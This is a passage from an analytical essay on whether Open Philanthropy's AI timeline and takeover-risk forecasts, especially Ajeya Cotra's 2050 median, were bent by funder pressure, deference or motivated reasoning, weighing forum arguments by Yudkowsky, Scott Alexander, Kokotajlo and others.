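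Yudkowsky's full charge doesn't require anyone to have knowingly let the funder shape the forecasts. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, had seen the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and to let others check the reasoning. He agreed that publication by a large funder complicated matters, but thought this was minor compared with the benefit of having the discussion at all. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest, but thought they had failed to realise how hard it is to form beliefs "that aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends".

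This is the most plausible form of the too-late charge, because it could be true even if the researchers believed every number they wrote. It is also very hard to test, because the people whose approval mattered could be academics, donors, colleagues or AI safety researchers, and these groups expected AI at very different times. A critic could explain a median of 2035 as easily as one of 2060 by giving more weight to one group or another.

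The commenter titotal objected that nobody yet knows whether the old estimates were bad, since neither AGI nor the catastrophe has happened. Another commenter compared Cotra's dates with Yudkowsky's scattered remarks, which seemed to imply that AI would kill everyone by about 2028 to 2030. This commenter calculated that Yudkowsky will have been closer than Cotra if AI able to do that and then run the economy by itself arrives before 2037, and gave that outcome a 55% chance. Cotra will have been closer if it arrives later. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had named a direction for Cotra's error only because people insisted on one.

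### Criticism in a safe direction

Yudkowsky also said that Open Philanthropy's 2023 worldviews contest had "predictably" given all its money to entries arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. He compared such entries to complaining, under Stalin, that the country needs two Stalins. His point was that an institution can look brave by paying for criticism that urges it further in the direction where it is already wrong.

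"All" is a slight exaggeration, since five of the six winning essays argued for a more reassuring view. Yudkowsky explained the superforecasters' late dates the same way.

A commenter argued that a funder worried about its image might just as easily want superforecasters to be *more* extreme than itself, so that its own views would look moderate. The commenter also doubted that the contest revealed much about Open Philanthropy's preferences, because the organisation would probably not have held one if FTX hadn't started a similar contest and then collapsed. Yudkowsky responded that he should become somewhat more inclined to think that the superforecasters had simply been bad at AI and had delivered "an honest terrible report".

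His theory is weak here because it fits almost any outcome. If the forecasters had agreed with Open Philanthropy, he could have called it conformity, and when they disagreed, he called it the kind of disagreement the funder wanted. Only much earlier dates would have counted against him.

### Did the data leave Cotra a choice?

In February 2026, a commenter on Alexander's retrospective offered a more careful version of the suspicion that 2050 was chosen before the calculation was done. Alexander had blamed Cotra's error mainly on one bad estimate of algorithmic progress. The commenter suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion beforehand, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted some other input until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most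 of the time, not to deceit.

As evidence, the commenter said that Carlsmith's 5% looked like the product of a similar pressure, and that Carlsmith and Cotra both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra had said that her revision came mostly from thinking and talking to people. Since no major event explained the change, the commenter saw no obvious reason for it to follow the general mood. But the commenter noted that both revisions came before the largest shift in mood, which occurred with ChatGPT's release.

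Alexander replied that looking into the accusation had made him believe it less. He said Cotra had little freedom to choose a different rate of algorithmic progress, because she had used the only study available. She had admitted to rounding the rate down, but even if she had rounded it up, her date would still have been much too late. He also thought her other inputs were more or less correct, and said one can make this accusation against anyone who makes a claim.

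The commenter answered by citing Cotra's 2022 update, which listed about five changes that shortened her timelines. None was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given earlier dates all along. The commenter worried about being paranoid and about a hypothesis so difficult to disprove, but thought work done at Open Philanthropy was a fairer target than independent work would have been. Several of Open Philanthropy's reports seemed to have the same problem.

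Alexander is nearly right about the rate, since neither of Cotra's two sources gave a rate as fast as the one Epoch AI later measured. But he is wrong that this left her little freedom over the *date*. She could have dropped the tenfold increase over the brain's computing power, which the data didn't require. Kokotajlo also got a much earlier median from inputs he preferred.

The commenter has therefore shown that Cotra could have adjusted the model to reach a comfortable date, but not that she did. Her choices moved the date in both directions, which is evidence that she wasn't seeking the latest date possible. But she would also have made such a mix of choices if she were aiming for a particular year, because she would have needed to offset each change in one direction with a change in the other.

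The direction of the later revisions is weak evidence too. If an honest forecaster's revision has an even chance of following the general mood, and a forecaster under social pressure always follows it, then one matching revision favours pressure by 2 to 1 and two independent ones by 4 to 1. The real ratio must be lower, because Cotra and Carlsmith were colleagues, so their revisions were hardly independent, and because AI was improving, which gave honest forecasters and everyone around them the same reason to move. Cotra's remark that events mattered little to her only partly weakens the second reason, since the people she talked to had been watching the same events.

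It is also unclear whose pressure would have produced the 2050 date. Pressure from the people who kept telling Cotra that her timelines were too long could explain why she moved to 2040, but it would have made her original date earlier. The commenter's theory works only if a different group influenced her more in 2020 than in 2022. That group could have been academics or the wider public, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence that she was trying to satisfy them.

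Old versions of her spreadsheet would be a better test. If the inputs changed substantially between drafts while the median stayed near 2050, tuning would look likely. But some inputs, such as the anchors' weights, hardly affect the median, so changes in those alone would be weak evidence of tuning.

### Staff, grantees and admirers

The people accusing Open Philanthropy often don't distinguish between three kinds of influence that would leave different evidence. A funder can pressure its own staff, favour grantees who share its views, or have admirers who repeat what it says.

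If staff were under pressure, their private estimates should differ from the published ones in a consistent direction. There is some sign of this before ChatGPT. MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy had shorter timelines than the published ones. Buck thought that most people working on its AI grants considered a takeover more likely than Carlsmith did, and he had found Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time. On both timelines and takeover risk, the best-known report was milder than the views insiders attribute to their circle.

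That pattern could come from pressure or from who wrote the reports. Someone with an extreme view may see less point in spending a year on a model, and a careful writer who answers every objection may end up with a more moderate conclusion. Nobody in the thread recalled a manager asking for a later date or holding back a report because its date was too early. Davidson's 2021 spreadsheet also counts against the idea that staff worked on short timelines only after such timelines became respectable.

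The account of a confidential talk in 2018 comes closest to a report of people keeping quiet. The commenter, who attended the talk, believed that such secrecy was "a significant part of the dynamics" around what the organisation believed and signalled. But the speakers were outside advisers with their own reason for caution, so they could have kept quiet without a boss or donor asking them to.

If the funder favoured grantees who agreed with it, applicants with short timelines would get less money, or funded researchers would come to share the funder's dates. Yudkowsky's recollection about MIRI is evidence of this, as is the $500,000 grant. When another participant asked how a funder's attitude could spoil the work of sincere researchers, Yudkowsky blamed both selection and researchers knowing "where their bread is buttered". He had no estimate of how much each contributed.

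The former researcher from Berkeley remembered the opposite. When the researcher asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for the funder's view on some question, the staff member declined to answer so that grantees wouldn't adjust their opinions to match. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that the group was too opinionated to be swayed. The refusal shows that at least one staff member recognised the problem, but it probably had a limited effect on timelines, since anyone could read the funder's dates online.

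In a forum discussion of Davidson's model, one commenter reported a "deeply concerning impression" that Open Philanthropy's timelines were two to three times as long as the median safety researcher's. The commenter suspected that funders dismissed the gap because people who expect AI soon are more likely to become safety researchers. If the impression was right, many researchers in a field that depended heavily on this funder hadn't adopted its dates. The gap would have been smaller if the funder had strongly selected for researchers who shared its views. This is only one person's impression, but it predates the arguments of 2025.

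Deference doesn't require money. It would show up as people repeating the same dates when they had nothing to gain. Clarke's survey found something close to that, with respondents naming Cotra more often than any other outside authority. The Berkeley researcher agreed that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, but thought they did so mostly because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers. The researcher added that Yudkowsky's admirers defer to him for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer.

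*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes the opposite complaint to his. Its writer worries that if a community wrongly believes AI will probably kill everyone soon, funders and people choosing careers will make worse decisions, and many people's wellbeing will suffer. Deference can therefore make forecast dates earlier or later, depending on whom people admire.

After AI's unexpectedly fast progress on the MATH test, one forum writer moved their median forecast to about 2050 and described hesitating to adopt views as worrying as those of Karnofsky, Cotra and others in the "OpenPhil cluster". This writer placed Open Philanthropy at the alarming end of respectable opinion. Its reports may have both led such readers to expect AI sooner and reassured others who had already expected it by 2035.

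Yudkowsky would still hold the funder responsible. He said that the 2020 report reflected worse on Open Philanthropy, which sponsored and cited it, than on Cotra, because he blames the people who select and reward an opinion more than the person they selected. He would not have objected if the report had been labelled as obviously wrong but something that might be useful to build on. Another commenter thought this harsh, arguing that the report had never claimed much confidence in its assumptions and had moved people in the right direction when many effective altruists expected AI even later. The commenter also saw Cotra's shortening of her own timelines within two years as a sign that the organisation was not hopelessly broken.

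### Remembering after the answer looks clear

Nearly everyone in these discussions was recalling events from three to nine years earlier, and rapid progress had since made short timelines look wise. People who had expected AI soon had a reason to remember saying so, and people who had worked with the funder had a reason to remember it as open-minded. The respondents were also self-selected, and many were friends, colleagues or former grantees of the people involved. Current employees and hopeful applicants had more to lose by describing pressure, so their silence doesn't show that there was none.

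The thread contains a clear example of how memory shifts. Yudkowsky said that he had disliked the title "AI 2027" but hadn't objected because he expected no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have listened, and recalled that for a while he had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" as his preferred title. When someone asked about his top choice, he looked up the survey the team had used to pick a name and found that he had ranked that title third, behind two that included the year 2027. He now thought it was the only one of the three that would have been an improvement. Although he was being candid and the events were recent, he had remembered the title that looked best in hindsight as the one he preferred at the time.

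Yudkowsky called his silence about the title a possible error. He had held back with Open Philanthropy in much the same way. He wrote that he expected his 2021 critique to have roughly no effect, and so put no more effort into persuading an organisation he considered beyond repair. Karnofsky had published a long reply to it within the month. The reply didn't concede the main point, but it suggests that Yudkowsky's impression of who would listen was not always reliable.

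One participant, reading about the confidential talk of 2018, wished people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they couldn't share. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the original can check that it produces the same code. If the advisers had published one in 2018, they could now prove which dates they had in mind.
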